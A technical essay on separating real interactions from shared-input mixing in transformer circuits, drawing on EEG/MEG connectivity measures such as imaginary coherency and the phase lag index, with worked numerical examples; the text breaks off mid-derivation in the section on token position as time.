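# Telling real interactions from shared mixing in transformer circuits

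## How the parts of a transformer share one vector

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in a stretch of text and scores every candidate for the next piece. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network gets from the text to the scores, including what its internal parts do and which parts affect which. Each part adds its output to one common vector, and each later part takes its input from that same vector, so no two parts have a direct connection. Two parts can therefore rise and fall together across thousands of sentences even though neither affects the other. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with scalp recordings, where one source in the brain reaches many electrodes at once, and they have developed measures of coupling that ignore such mixing. Whether those measures could help with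 transformers depends on how the common vector works.

### The running sum

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token position a vector of numbers called the embedding. In GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is still a standard test model, the vector has 768 numbers. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes the network as having 12 layers of 12 attention heads and 124 million parameters.

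Each layer contains an attention step and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Neither replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth is a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. At one token position, the stream entering layer $l$ is

$$x_l = x_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{l-1} (a_k + m_k)$$

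where $x_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is the summed output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP block. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits.

Researchers say a component "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the stream by an input matrix, and "writes to" the stream when it multiplies the result of its computation by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream. A component can be an attention head, an MLP block, a single neuron or a learned feature (a direction in the stream that represents some property of the text), as long as we treat it as a unit.

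Attention heads move information between token positions. A head's query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the information comes from. For a destination token $i$ and an earlier token $j$, the head computes the score $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what information the head moves, so its output at token $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$. The heads in a layer run in parallel on the same input, so one head's output can reach other heads only in later layers. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It projects the stream up to a larger set of neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back down.

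Because the first and last steps are matrix multiplications, multiplying an earlier component's output matrix by a later component's input matrix gives the effective connection between them, even across many layers. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product virtual weights. Every earlier component has virtual weights to every later one, whether or not the model uses the connection. Components also share limited space in the stream. Elhage and colleagues count 100 neurons per dimension that have already written to the stream halfway through a 50-layer model, and another 100 per dimension that have yet to read from it. They saw hints that some neurons and heads mainly free up space by reading what another component wrote and adding its negative.

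### Additive, but not linear

Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as having "a deeply linear structure". *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University site, examines what this linearity refers to. Adding a vector $v$ to the stream at layer $q$ also changes the later terms of the sum, so the final stream does not simply shift by $v$. The later terms change because each later component computes its output from the altered stream, through the nonlinear functions in the MLP blocks, through attention, and through a normalization step that rescales the vector before each read. The note adds that even a network with no running sum can be written as a weighted sum, by giving weight one to the latest layer's output and zero to everything before it, so the form by itself guarantees very little.

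The objection seems right, but for any given input, the stream still splits exactly into the contributions of its components. This split doesn't show what would happen if one contribution were missing, so researchers have to intervene on the running model to find out.

Some recent models replace the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with several parallel streams and learned matrices that mix them between layers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a design called Attention Residuals (Kimi, 2026), in which each layer takes a learned weighted mixture of the earlier outputs instead of the fixed sum used in a standard transformer (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). The weights are a softmax over the match between a learned vector for the layer and each earlier output (*Depth Memory*, 2026). In both designs, all the heads of a layer still start from one common input vector, so the problem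 of shared input remains.

Most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several, as *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) points out. The researchers trained a small model with four streams and found that streams 1 and 3 held similar representations but affected the model's predictions differently. When they blanked out both streams, restoring only stream 3 undid on average 82 percent of the damage to predictions, while restoring only stream 1 undid 67 percent. GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, the subjects of much of the detailed work on circuits, all use the plain sum.

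### Circuits, and the one for indirect objects

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for some behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition of a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial share of the full model's performance on a task. The nodes are usually heads and MLP blocks. An edge means that one component reads what another wrote to the stream, so anyone who draws an edge is claiming that the two components interact.

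*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-known circuits. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. A simple procedure solves the task by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and returning the one that is left. The researchers traced something close to this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero, so 0.1 and 0.10 are different heads.

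| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, turn the name movers away from "John" |
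| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to a name and write its negative |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over name-moving once the name movers are gone |

With every other head disabled, these 26 kept 87 percent of the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. It fell so little because backup heads that had contributed little before now contributed a good deal, and the negative head 10.7 even switched to supporting the right answer. They guessed that dropout, the random disabling of units during training, had taught the model to cope with missing parts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backup heads switch on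 at all. They varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it, and seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect responded in proportion. All seven were already opposing that signal in the intact model.

### Testing for an interaction

Ablating a component means disabling it by replacing its output, and the result depends on the replacement. Zero is a poor replacement, though an obvious one, because later components may rely on the output's usual average as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name appears at a certain position but removes which name it is. A third option, resampling, replaces the component's output with its output on another input.

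Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a chosen comparison input. Makou and colleagues break the method into three runs. The experimenter first runs the model on the original, clean prompt and stores all the activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt, for instance one with different names. In the third run, the experimenter repeats one of these runs with a single component's activation taken from the other, and lets everything after that component proceed normally. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

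Patching measures a total effect, including any part that passes through other components. A direct interaction excludes that part. Component A interacts directly with component B if changing A's output changes B's output while everything else B reads stays fixed. To test this, the experimenter replaces only A's term in the running sum that B reads and checks whether B's output changes.

Wang and colleagues built a close approximation called path patching. They replace one head's output with its value from another sentence, freeze all the other heads at their original values, record what the receiving component would now compute, and pass only that change on to the rest of the model. They let the MLP blocks recompute, so their "direct" effects include routes through those blocks, which is slightly looser than the definition above. When they patched the four S-inhibition heads along their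 paths into the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", which is good evidence of a real interaction.

### Coupling with no interaction behind it

Heads 9.6 and 9.9, by contrast, sit in the same layer, so neither can affect the other on a given text. Both attend to "Mary" and copy the name. If the name changes from sentence to sentence, their outputs should change together, and an analyst who only correlated them would see a strong link.

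The algebra takes one line. Let $r$ be the vector that two components read, through the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and let $\mu$ be its average. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(W_1 r,\, W_2 r) = \mathbb{E}\big[W_1 (r-\mu)(r-\mu)^\top W_2^\top\big] = W_1\, \mathrm{Cov}(r)\, W_2^\top$$

The right-hand side has no term for an effect of one component on the other, yet the result can be large, even when the components read along perpendicular directions. For example, an invented stream has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1. One component reads their sum and the other reads their difference, so the two directions are perpendicular. The covariance of the two readings is 9 − 1 = 8 and each reading has variance 9 + 1 = 10, so the correlation is 0.8. The formula is exact only for the linear first step. The softmax and the other nonlinear functions then change the numbers, but both components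 still depend on the same vector.

This is common input, the first of three sources of apparent coupling. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) correlate the activity of attention heads over a large body of text. They report that common input inflates the correlations within a layer "by orders of magnitude" and call it the dominant artifact in their setting.

A second source is overlap in what components write. Suppose two components add the amounts $s_1$ and $s_2$ along unit vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$. An analyst who measures the first component by projecting the stream onto $u_1$ obtains $s_1 + (u_1 \cdot u_2)\, s_2$, plus any contributions from other components along $u_1$. The name movers and the negative name movers write along similar directions with opposite signs, so projecting the stream onto those directions mixes the contributions of all five heads. In a transformer,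 the analyst can avoid this by recording each output before the model adds it to the sum, but later components receive only the sum. Components whose outputs overlap can also interact. Wang and colleagues found that the later name-moving and negative heads depend on the earlier ones.

The third source is cross-talk between features. A model can represent more features than its stream has dimensions, which is called superposition, and then the features cannot all be at right angles. If two of them have a cosine of 0.1, a component that reads along the first also picks up a tenth of the second. Changing the second feature therefore changes the component's output, so cross-talk shows up in the causal test. Common input does not, because changing 9.6 does nothing to 9.9. A test of direct interaction can thus show that an effect exists without showing whether it is useful to the model.

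The comparison with brain recordings is imperfect because a transformer's components read the mixed vector themselves. A scalp electrode measures a weighted sum of many sources, but no neuron takes that sum as input, and removing the electrode doesn't change how the brain works. An analyst who discards everything that this mixing could have produced may still miss a real interaction. In a transformer, head 8.6 can influence head 9.9 only by changing the stream, and the same stream makes 9.9 look coupled to 9.6. A method that removes whatever two components share may therefore remove the influence of 8.6 along with the false link.

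## Brain recordings: rejecting coupling that has no time lag

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, and a magnetoencephalogram (MEG) records the magnetic fields that the same brain currents produce just outside the head. Both kinds of sensor sit some distance from the cells they measure, so each patch of active cortex reaches many sensors and each sensor picks up many patches. Researchers call this volume conduction in EEG and field spread in MEG. The problem is worse for EEG because the skull smears voltages across the scalp but barely distorts magnetic fields (Leahy and Medani, 2026, *Exploring Brain Networks Using Noninvasive Electrophysiological Measurements*). Two electrodes that record the same patch will show strong functional connectivity even if no two parts of the brain are interacting.

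The best-known remedy uses time delays. Signals spread through the head practically instantaneously, whereas one brain region takes time to affect another, so a consistent delay between two recordings can't come from the spread alone. *Identifying true brain interaction from EEG data* (Nolte, Bai and colleagues, 2004) built a measure on this idea, and several others followed. All of these measures need a time axis, and it isn't obvious what would serve as one in a transformer. They also have weaknesses when used on brain recordings, which are easiest to understand from the equations for the mixing.

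### Why independent sources leave no imaginary part

Suppose the head contains several sources with activities $s_1(t), s_2(t)$ and so on. The sensors record

$$x(t) = A\, s(t)$$

where the entry $a_{ik}$ of the matrix $A$ is the strength with which source $k$ reaches sensor $i$. The entries are real numbers, and the readings at time $t$ depend only on what the sources do at time $t$. Vinck, Oostenveld and colleagues, in *An improved index of phase-synchronization for electrophysiological data*, trace both properties to a simplified, quasi-static form of Maxwell's equations. It holds at the usual EEG and MEG frequencies but may fail at thousands of cycles per second. An entry can also be negative, for instance when two sensors lie on opposite sides of a source's field.

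To look for delays, the analyst cuts the recording into segments and takes the Fourier transform of each one. At a chosen frequency, the transform gives one complex number per signal and segment. The length of this number is the strength of the oscillation, and its angle is the phase, meaning how far through its cycle the oscillation is. The transform is linear, so the mixing carries over unchanged:

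$$X_i = \sum_k a_{ik} S_k$$

Next, the analyst multiplies one sensor's number by the complex conjugate of another's (the same number with the sign of its angle reversed) and averages the products over segments. This average is the cross-spectrum, $G_{ij} = \langle X_i X_j^* \rangle$. The angle of each product is the phase difference between the two sensors. If the sensors rise and fall together, or in exact opposition, the product is a real number. If one lags behind the other by any other amount, the product has an imaginary part.

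Substituting the mixture into the cross-spectrum gives

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k \sum_l a_{ik}\, a_{jl}\, \langle S_k S_l^* \rangle$$

If the sources are independent and have zero mean, then $\langle S_k S_l^* \rangle = \langle S_k \rangle \langle S_l^* \rangle = 0$ for any two different sources. Only the terms with $k = l$ remain:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k a_{ik}\, a_{jk}\, \langle |S_k|^2 \rangle$$

Here $\langle |S_k|^2 \rangle$ is the power of source $k$. The powers and the weights are all real, so the sum is real for any number of sources and any head shape. It is usually not zero, because one source that reaches both sensors is enough to make it positive or negative. But an imaginary part can appear only if at least two sources depend on each other.

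The same argument works without complex numbers. In *Analyzing Coupled Brain Sources*, Nolte, Ziehe and colleagues correlate sensor $i$'s signal with sensor $j$'s signal a little later, then correlate $j$'s with $i$'s a little later, and subtract one result from the other. Independent sources contribute equally to both correlations, so their contributions cancel, apart from chance fluctuations. They applied this method to 93 MEG channels recorded while a person made finger movements. One of the interactions they extracted linked eye blinks to the visual cortex. It peaked at a delay of about 120 milliseconds, which matches the time the primary visual cortex takes to respond to something seen. This result is reassuring because blinks change what reaches the visual cortex.

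Nolte, Ziehe and colleagues also write that a nonzero imaginary part "must necessarily reflect a true interaction". This goes a little further than their derivation, which only shows that the sources are not independent. Suppose a third region drives two others, one after 10 milliseconds and the other after 20. The two will show a consistent lag even though neither affects the other. A nonzero imaginary part therefore rules out a single source reaching both sensors as the full explanation, but the two sources may still share a common input. Palva, Wang and colleagues explicitly leave such common drive out of their critical study of these measures, *Ghost interactions in MEG/EEG source space* (2018).

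### What each measure keeps and discards

The size of the cross-spectrum depends on how strong the signals are, so analysts divide by their power. The result is the coherency,

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\langle X_i X_j^* \rangle}{\sqrt{\langle |X_i|^2 \rangle \langle |X_j|^2 \rangle}}$$

The length of the coherency, called the coherence, runs from 0 to 1 and includes everything that mixing contributes. Imaginary coherency is $\mathrm{Im}\, C_{ij}$, which discards the real part and with it all zero-lag coupling. If the coherency has length $c$ and angle $\varphi$, its imaginary part is $c \sin\varphi$, so it depends on the lag as well as on the strength of the coupling. It is largest when the lag is a quarter of a cycle and zero when the two signals are in step or exactly opposed.

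The phase lag index, which Stam and colleagues proposed in 2007, keeps only the direction of the lag:

$$\mathrm{PLI} = \big|\langle \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{Im}\, X_i X_j^*) \rangle\big|$$

The phase lag index scores each segment +1 if one sensor leads and −1 if the other does, then takes the absolute value of the average. The index is 0 if each sensor leads equally often and 1 if the same sensor always leads. It discards the size of the lag and the strength of both signals. *How Functional Connectivity Measures Affect the Outcomes of Global Neuronal Network Characteristics* quotes the original rationale, that a consistent nonzero lag "cannot be explained by volume conduction from a single strong source".

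A drawback is that a small lag and a large one count the same, so a little noise can turn a slight lead into a slight lag and flip the vote. Vinck and colleagues introduced the weighted phase lag index to fix this. It weights each vote by the size of the imaginary part:

$$\mathrm{wPLI} = \frac{\big|\langle \mathrm{Im}\, X_i X_j^* \rangle\big|}{\langle |\mathrm{Im}\, X_i X_j^*| \rangle}$$

Segments with almost no lag now contribute almost nothing. The numerator is the same as for imaginary coherency, but the denominator contains only imaginary parts, so it excludes the power that the sensors share at zero lag.

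Orthogonalized amplitude correlation concerns a different kind of coupling. Two regions may become strongly active at the same moments without keeping a fixed phase relation, so analysts also correlate the amplitude envelopes of the signals, which trace how strong each oscillation is over time. Mixing inflates this correlation too. The remedy is to remove from one signal, at each moment, whatever is in phase with the other. With $X$ and $Y$ now standing for the two signals over time as complex numbers,

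$$Y_{\perp X} = \mathrm{Im}\!\left(Y\, \frac{X^*}{|X|}\right)$$

The analyst correlates $|X|$ with $|Y_{\perp X}|$, does the same with the roles reversed, and averages the two correlations. In *Measuring functional connectivity in MEG*, Brookes, Woolrich and Barnes (2012) used a closely related method, subtracting a scaled copy of one signal from the other before comparing power.

All these averages come from a limited number of segments, which matters when the values are small. Nolte and Marzetti note in *Methods to estimate functional and effective brain connectivity from MEG data* that independent sources still produce random imaginary parts, which shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of averages. Taking the absolute value turns these fluctuations into a positive bias. With 50 independent segments and no coupling, for instance, the phase lag index averages about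 0.11. Vinck and colleagues derived estimators that correct for this bias.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Two sources $s_1$ and $s_2$ have unit power, and each leaks into the other's sensor with weight 0.4:

$$x = s_1 + 0.4\, s_2, \qquad y = s_2 + 0.4\, s_1$$

If the sources are independent, the cross-spectrum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and each sensor has power 1 + 0.16 = 1.16. The correlation is 0.8 / 1.16 = 0.69, so an analyst who used ordinary coherence would report a strong connection. The imaginary part of the coherency is 0, which correctly indicates no interaction.

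If the sources now interact with a coherency of 0.4 at a lag of a quarter cycle, then $\langle S_1 S_2^* \rangle = 0.4i$. Vinck and colleagues show that mixing multiplies the imaginary part of the cross-spectrum by $a_{11}a_{22} - a_{12}a_{21}$, which is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 here. The imaginary part becomes 0.84 × 0.4 = 0.336, and dividing by 1.16 gives an imaginary coherency of 0.29, so the measure detects the interaction but underestimates its strength.

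Finally, a third sensor lies near the first source. It records $z = s_3 + 0.4\, s_1$, where $s_3$ is independent of everything else, and we compare it with a clean recording of $s_2$. Although $s_3$ does not interact with $s_2$, $s_1$ does, and the part of $s_1$ that leaks into $z$ keeps its lag. The cross-spectrum is 0.4 × 0.4$i$ = 0.16$i$, and the imaginary coherency is 0.16 / √1.16, or about 0.15. This is a ghost interaction. Its imaginary coherency is about half that of the real interaction, and its phase does not show that it is a ghost.

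The table adds the phase lag indices and one more case, in which the sources have the same coherency of 0.4 but no lag. The index values assume Gaussian signals. For such signals, the phase lag index $p$ is the imaginary part of the coherency $C$ divided by $\sqrt{1 - (\mathrm{Re}\, C)^2}$, and the weighted index is $2p/(1+p^2)$.

| Case | Coherence | Imaginary coherency | PLI | wPLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
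| Independent sources, mixed | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quarter-cycle interaction, no mixing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Quarter-cycle interaction, mixed | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Zero-lag interaction, mixed | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ghost between $z$ and $s_2$ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

Vinck and colleagues prove that, for any two sources, both phase lag indices give the same value with and without mixing. This doesn't help with the ghost, because it involves a third source.

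Imaginary coherency can be put right for two sources as well. Pascual-Marqui (2007), in *Coherence and phase synchronization*, divides the imaginary part by the power that is left after removing the zero-lag part:

$$\rho_L = \frac{\mathrm{Im}\, G_{xy}}{\sqrt{G_{xx} G_{yy} - (\mathrm{Re}\, G_{xy})^2}}$$

In the example this is 0.336 / √(1.3456 − 0.64) = 0.336 / 0.84 = 0.40, the same as for the unmixed sources. Bruña, Maestú and Pereda (2017), in *Phase Locking Value revisited*, apply the same correction to the phase-locking value, which is the length of the average phase-difference vector when every segment counts equally. They point out that without the correction, the imaginary part of this average can't exceed the sine of the lag, even for perfectly coupled signals.

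*Instantaneous and lagged measurements of linear and nonlinear dependence* (Pascual-Marqui, 2007) splits the total dependence between two signals into the sum of an instantaneous part and a lagged part. For the mixed sensors with the quarter-cycle interaction, the total is 0.82, of which 0.65 is instantaneous and 0.17 is lagged. Nearly four fifths of the dependence between these sensors therefore comes from mixing, even though the sources do interact.

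Mixing can raise imaginary coherency as well as lower it. Vinck and colleagues give the example of two sources that almost cancel each other out. If each leaks into the other's sensor at half strength, the power at the sensors drops to about a quarter of its original value, while the imaginary part of the cross-spectrum drops only to three quarters, so imaginary coherency roughly triples. The measure is reliable evidence of some dependence, but its size is hard to interpret.

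Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *How large an effect would we have seen?*, ran a similar check with simulated effects before trying to decode imagined speech from EEG. For a pure zero-lag common source, the phase-locking value was 0.75 and the imaginary coherency was 0.05. They also tested the common average reference, a standard step that subtracts the mean of all channels from each one. This mixes a little of every channel into every other. With one very strong channel present, it raised the phase-locking value by 0.48, while the three lag-based measures they tested fell slightly.

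A measure that always returned zero would pass both tests, so Adeika and Osuagwu also replaced part of one region's signal with a delayed copy of another's, using a different delay pattern for each class of trial. The statistic for how well the weighted phase lag index separated the classes rose from about 5 to 1,786. Together, these results are good evidence that lag-based measures reject pure mixing and respond to real lags. However, the common-source test contained no real interaction, so it could not have produced a ghost.

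### Ghosts in simulated brains

Most analysts estimate the activity at each cortical location instead of comparing sensors directly. Pascual-Marqui recommends this, calling it "naïve and incorrect" to equate an electrode with the cortex beneath it. The estimate is another matrix multiplication, $\hat{s} = M x = (MA)\, s$. The mixing would be gone if $MA$ were the identity matrix, but infinitely many patterns of brain activity would produce the same sensor readings, so any choice of $M$ leaves some blurring, called leakage. The estimated sources are still a real-valued, instantaneous mixture of the true ones, so the derivation above still applies.

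Palva and colleagues studied how this remaining mixture affects lag-based measures. They distinguish true interactions from two kinds of false positive. An artificial interaction is coupling that mixing produces by itself, like the 0.69 in the example. A ghost interaction, which they also call spurious, comes from a real interaction but appears at the wrong location.

Their simple simulation used 169 sources in a 13 by 13 grid, each with 50,000 samples of filtered random noise. Each source leaked into its surroundings with a strength that fell off as a bell curve and stopped at three grid steps. The researchers looked at the strongest connections of two chosen sources. With no real coupling, the phase-locking value and the ordinary amplitude correlation both produced a dense cluster of artificial interactions around each of the two. The imaginary part of the phase-locking value and the orthogonalized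 amplitude correlation produced none.

Palva and colleagues then coupled the two chosen sources. The lag-based measures detected the real connection and rejected the artificial ones near each source. But, much like the ordinary measures, they also detected many false connections, or ghosts, between points around one source and points around the other. If each source's surroundings are a circle with a radius of three grid steps, each circle covers 29 grid points, so one real connection could produce up to 29 × 29 − 1 = 840 ghosts, though most would be faint.

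The second, more realistic simulation used one man's brain anatomy from an MRI scan. The researchers divided the cortex into 400 parcels and gave every parcel independent activity, except for one strongly coupled pair in the left and right visual cortex. They calculated what MEG and EEG sensors would record, estimated the activity of 8,196 sources from those simulated recordings, and combined the estimates back into the 400 parcels. Then they computed the coupling between all parcels with the imaginary phase-locking value, the weighted phase lag index and orthogonalized amplitude correlation. All three measures produced widespread ghosts. The maps show the 60 strongest connections for each measure, at least 59 of which must be false because only one pair of parcels interacted. A second example, with the real connection between a frontal and a parietal area, gave similar results.

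Palva and colleagues sort ten common measures by these results and by how they work. Five allow both kinds of false positive: coherence, the phase-locking value, mutual information, pairwise phase consistency and plain amplitude correlation. The other five reject artificial interactions but allow ghosts: imaginary coherency, the phase lag index, its weighted version, the imaginary phase-locking value and orthogonalized amplitude correlation.

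None of them can reject ghosts, because a ghost has a real lag. If location $u$ contains a fraction of $s_1$ and location $v$ contains a fraction of $s_2$, then the cross-spectrum of $u$ and $v$ contains the cross-spectrum of $s_1$ and $s_2$, scaled down by a real number, and scaling by a positive real number doesn't change the angle. Any measure that only tests pairs of signals for a consistent lag will therefore accept the copy as well as the original.

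Larger parcels don't solve this either. Palva and colleagues compared divisions of the cortex into 68, 148, 200 and 400 parcels, as well as 6,400 single sources, and found that mixing spread over a similar area each time. Ghost interactions can also appear far from the real connection, because leakage doesn't always decline smoothly with distance.

These are simulations with very strong coupling and no added measurement noise, though Palva and colleagues expect that noise wouldn't change the main findings. The mechanism follows directly from the algebra, so the existence of ghosts isn't in doubt. A ghost is evidence that something nearby interacts, so a researcher can tolerate it when asking only whether the two halves of the visual cortex communicate, but it is a serious error when the aim is to identify the two units that interact.

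### Real coupling that the correction removes

The measures also miss real interactions when two regions are coupled with no lag or in exactly opposite phase, because the imaginary part and every measure built on it are then zero. In the fourth row of the table, the sources have the same coherency as in the rows above, but imaginary coherency and both phase lag indices are 0. Coherence is 0.85, but mixing alone already gives 0.69, so an analyst can't tell how much of the coherence comes from mixing. More data can't fix this over-correction, because a real zero-lag interaction and a single source that reaches both sensors can produce exactly the same cross-spectrum.

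Mixing also distorts measurements of coupling with a small time lag. Palva and colleagues found that it pulls the observed phase difference toward zero, which raises the ordinary phase-locking value and lowers the imaginary one. In their simulations, stronger mixing always reduced the imaginary phase-locking value, most of all when the true coupling was strong. The weighted phase lag index stayed stable under mixing when there were two sources, but it also depended on the lag.

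Phase coupling also changes the result of orthogonalized amplitude correlation, which analysts use to measure whether two regions become strong together, regardless of phase. Palva and colleagues count this problem among their main findings. At any moment, $|Y_{\perp X}|$ equals $|Y|$ times the absolute sine of the phase difference. If the two recordings are always nearly in step, the correction removes almost all of $Y$, including any real amplitude coupling. If they are always about a quarter of a cycle apart, the correction removes almost nothing, so whatever $X$ has leaked into $Y$ stays in. With strong phase coupling near a quarter of a cycle, the simulations gave high amplitude correlations between sources whose amplitudes were unrelated.

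How often this happens in practice is less clear. *Dissociation between phase and power correlation networks in the human brain* splits the correlation of power between MEG signals into contributions from several statistics. Coherence accounts for about half of the correlation before orthogonalization and less than 10 percent afterwards. Most of what remains comes from non-Gaussian behaviour, such as simultaneous bursts in both signals. The correction therefore removes most of coherence's contribution on average, but an average over many pairs can hide individual pairs with strong coupling near a quarter of a cycle. Palva and colleagues' advice to check phase coupling alongside amplitude coupling therefore seems sensible.

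### Ways to reduce the ghosts

Palva and colleagues object to keeping only the strongest connection in each neighbourhood and treating the rest as its ghosts, because the strongest connection need not be the real one. Suppose two sources on the left each interact with a partner on the right. A location between the two left sources picks up both of their signals, and a location between the two partners picks up both of theirs. The false connection between these middle locations combines leakage from both real interactions and can be stronger than either.

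Colclough, Brookes and colleagues (2015), in *A symmetric multivariate leakage correction for MEG connectomes*, correct all regions at once instead of two at a time. *Development of human electrophysiological brain networks* applies the method to 16 regions and describes its steps. The procedure first finds the set of mutually uncorrelated signals closest to the data, then adjusts their directions and lengths to bring them as close as possible to the original signals. The correction is symmetric because no region serves as a fixed reference for correcting the others.

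Suppose that in the worked example we have clean recordings of $s_1$ and $s_2$ as well as the sensor $z = s_3 + 0.4\, s_1$. Orthogonalizing $z$ against $s_2$ changes nothing, because they have no correlation at zero lag. But $z$ and $s_1$ are correlated at zero lag, and correcting all three signals together removes that correlation by changing $z$ and $s_1$ a little. The share of $s_1$ in $z$ falls by nearly half, and the ghost between $z$ and $s_2$ falls from 0.15 to about 0.08. The real connection between $s_1$ and $s_2$ falls only from 0.40 to 0.39.

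After the correction, Colclough and colleagues compute partial correlations between the amplitude envelopes to measure what two regions share beyond what the other regions explain. They report accurate reconstructions of simple simulated networks, and also applied the method to resting recordings from eight people. Palva and colleagues accept that correcting all signals together greatly reduces ghosts. The method has the same drawback as before, and perhaps a larger one, because it removes every zero-lag correlation among all the regions, including any real ones. It also needs a signal for the region that leaks, so it can't separate $s_1$ from $z$ if $s_1$ is missing from the set.

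Hyperedge bundling, a 2018 method by several of the ghost study's researchers, keeps the ghosts and groups neighbouring connections into one bundle when their endpoints mix with each other. The analyst then reports that one area interacts with another, without claiming to know which connection in the bundle is real. This seems to me the more honest use of blurred data, but it doesn't identify the individual connections, which a wiring diagram needs.

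Palva and colleagues also advise against starting from a few chosen regions. An analyst who tests only the pair $z$ and $s_2$ would find a coupling of 0.15 and have no reason to doubt it. Mapping all the pairs would at least reveal the larger value next to it. Eight years later, Leahy and Medani still concluded that no single method completely resolves the problem, and recommended combining good source estimates, lag-based measures and control analyses.

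### Why comparing two conditions doesn't cancel the mixing

Many studies compare connectivity during a task with connectivity at rest. The head doesn't change between the two, so the leakage should be the same in both and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Leahy and Medani list this among the common strategies but warn that it depends on the leakage staying constant.

Pascual-Marqui shows that constant leakage is not enough. Take two locations with no activity of their own that both pick up a third, active location:

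$$X = cZ + \varepsilon_x, \qquad Y = dZ + \varepsilon_y$$

Here $Z$ is the active source, $c$ and $d$ are fixed leakage weights, and the two $\varepsilon$ terms are independent noise. The two locations do not interact, but their coherence depends on how strong the leaked signal is compared with the noise. If both weights are 1 and the source and the noise all have unit power, the coherence is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If the task doubles the source's amplitude, its power becomes 4 and the coherence rises to 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. This rise could be mistaken for a stronger connection between the two locations, although only the source's activity has changed.

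Lag-based measures avoid this error, since the imaginary part is zero in both conditions, but they are also difficult to compare. Nolte and Marzetti point out that independent activity enters the denominator of imaginary coherency and can lower it. For example, adding independent noise of unit power to each of two unit-power signals cuts an imaginary coherency of 0.4 to 0.2 without changing the interaction. A change in the lag has a similar effect. If the lag between two regions shortened from a quarter of a cycle to a twelfth, imaginary coherency would halve even though the regions were as tightly coupled as before. For this reason, Schoffelen (2011), in *coherence normalization*, a post to a mailing list for users of MEG software, declines to interpret differences in imaginary coherency.

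## Two attention heads reading the same text: does lag show interaction?

*Reconstructing Coherent Networks from Electroencephalography and Magnetoencephalography* sets out the two assumptions that lag-based measures depend on, that real interactions between brain regions always involve some delay and that mixing never does. A transformer has no clock, but its computation is ordered by token position and by layer depth, and either could serve as a time axis. Nobody seems to have published work applying imaginary coherency or the phase lag index to transformer components, so the examples in this section are hypothetical. Their numbers come from new calculations, not from a trained model.

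### Token position as time

To use token position as time, an analyst would run a text through the model, record one number per token from each of two components, and treat the two lists as signals. Frequencies are then measured in cycles per token and range from zero to one half.

Let $s(t)$ be some property of the token at position $t$, such as how rare the word is, with mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation between positions. One head attends to the current token and reports this property. Another head in the same layer attends to the previous token and reports the property there:

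$$x(t) = s(t), \qquad y(t) = s(t-1)$$

Both kinds of head exist. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 in the indirect-object circuit attend to the previous token, and Elhage and colleagues mention heads that mostly attend to the current token. Neither head in the example affects the other, so a good measure of interaction should return zero.

Delaying a signal by one token multiplies its Fourier transform by $e^{-2\pi i f}$. The coherency is therefore

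$$C_{xy} = e^{2\pi i f} = \cos 2\pi f + i \sin 2\pi f$$

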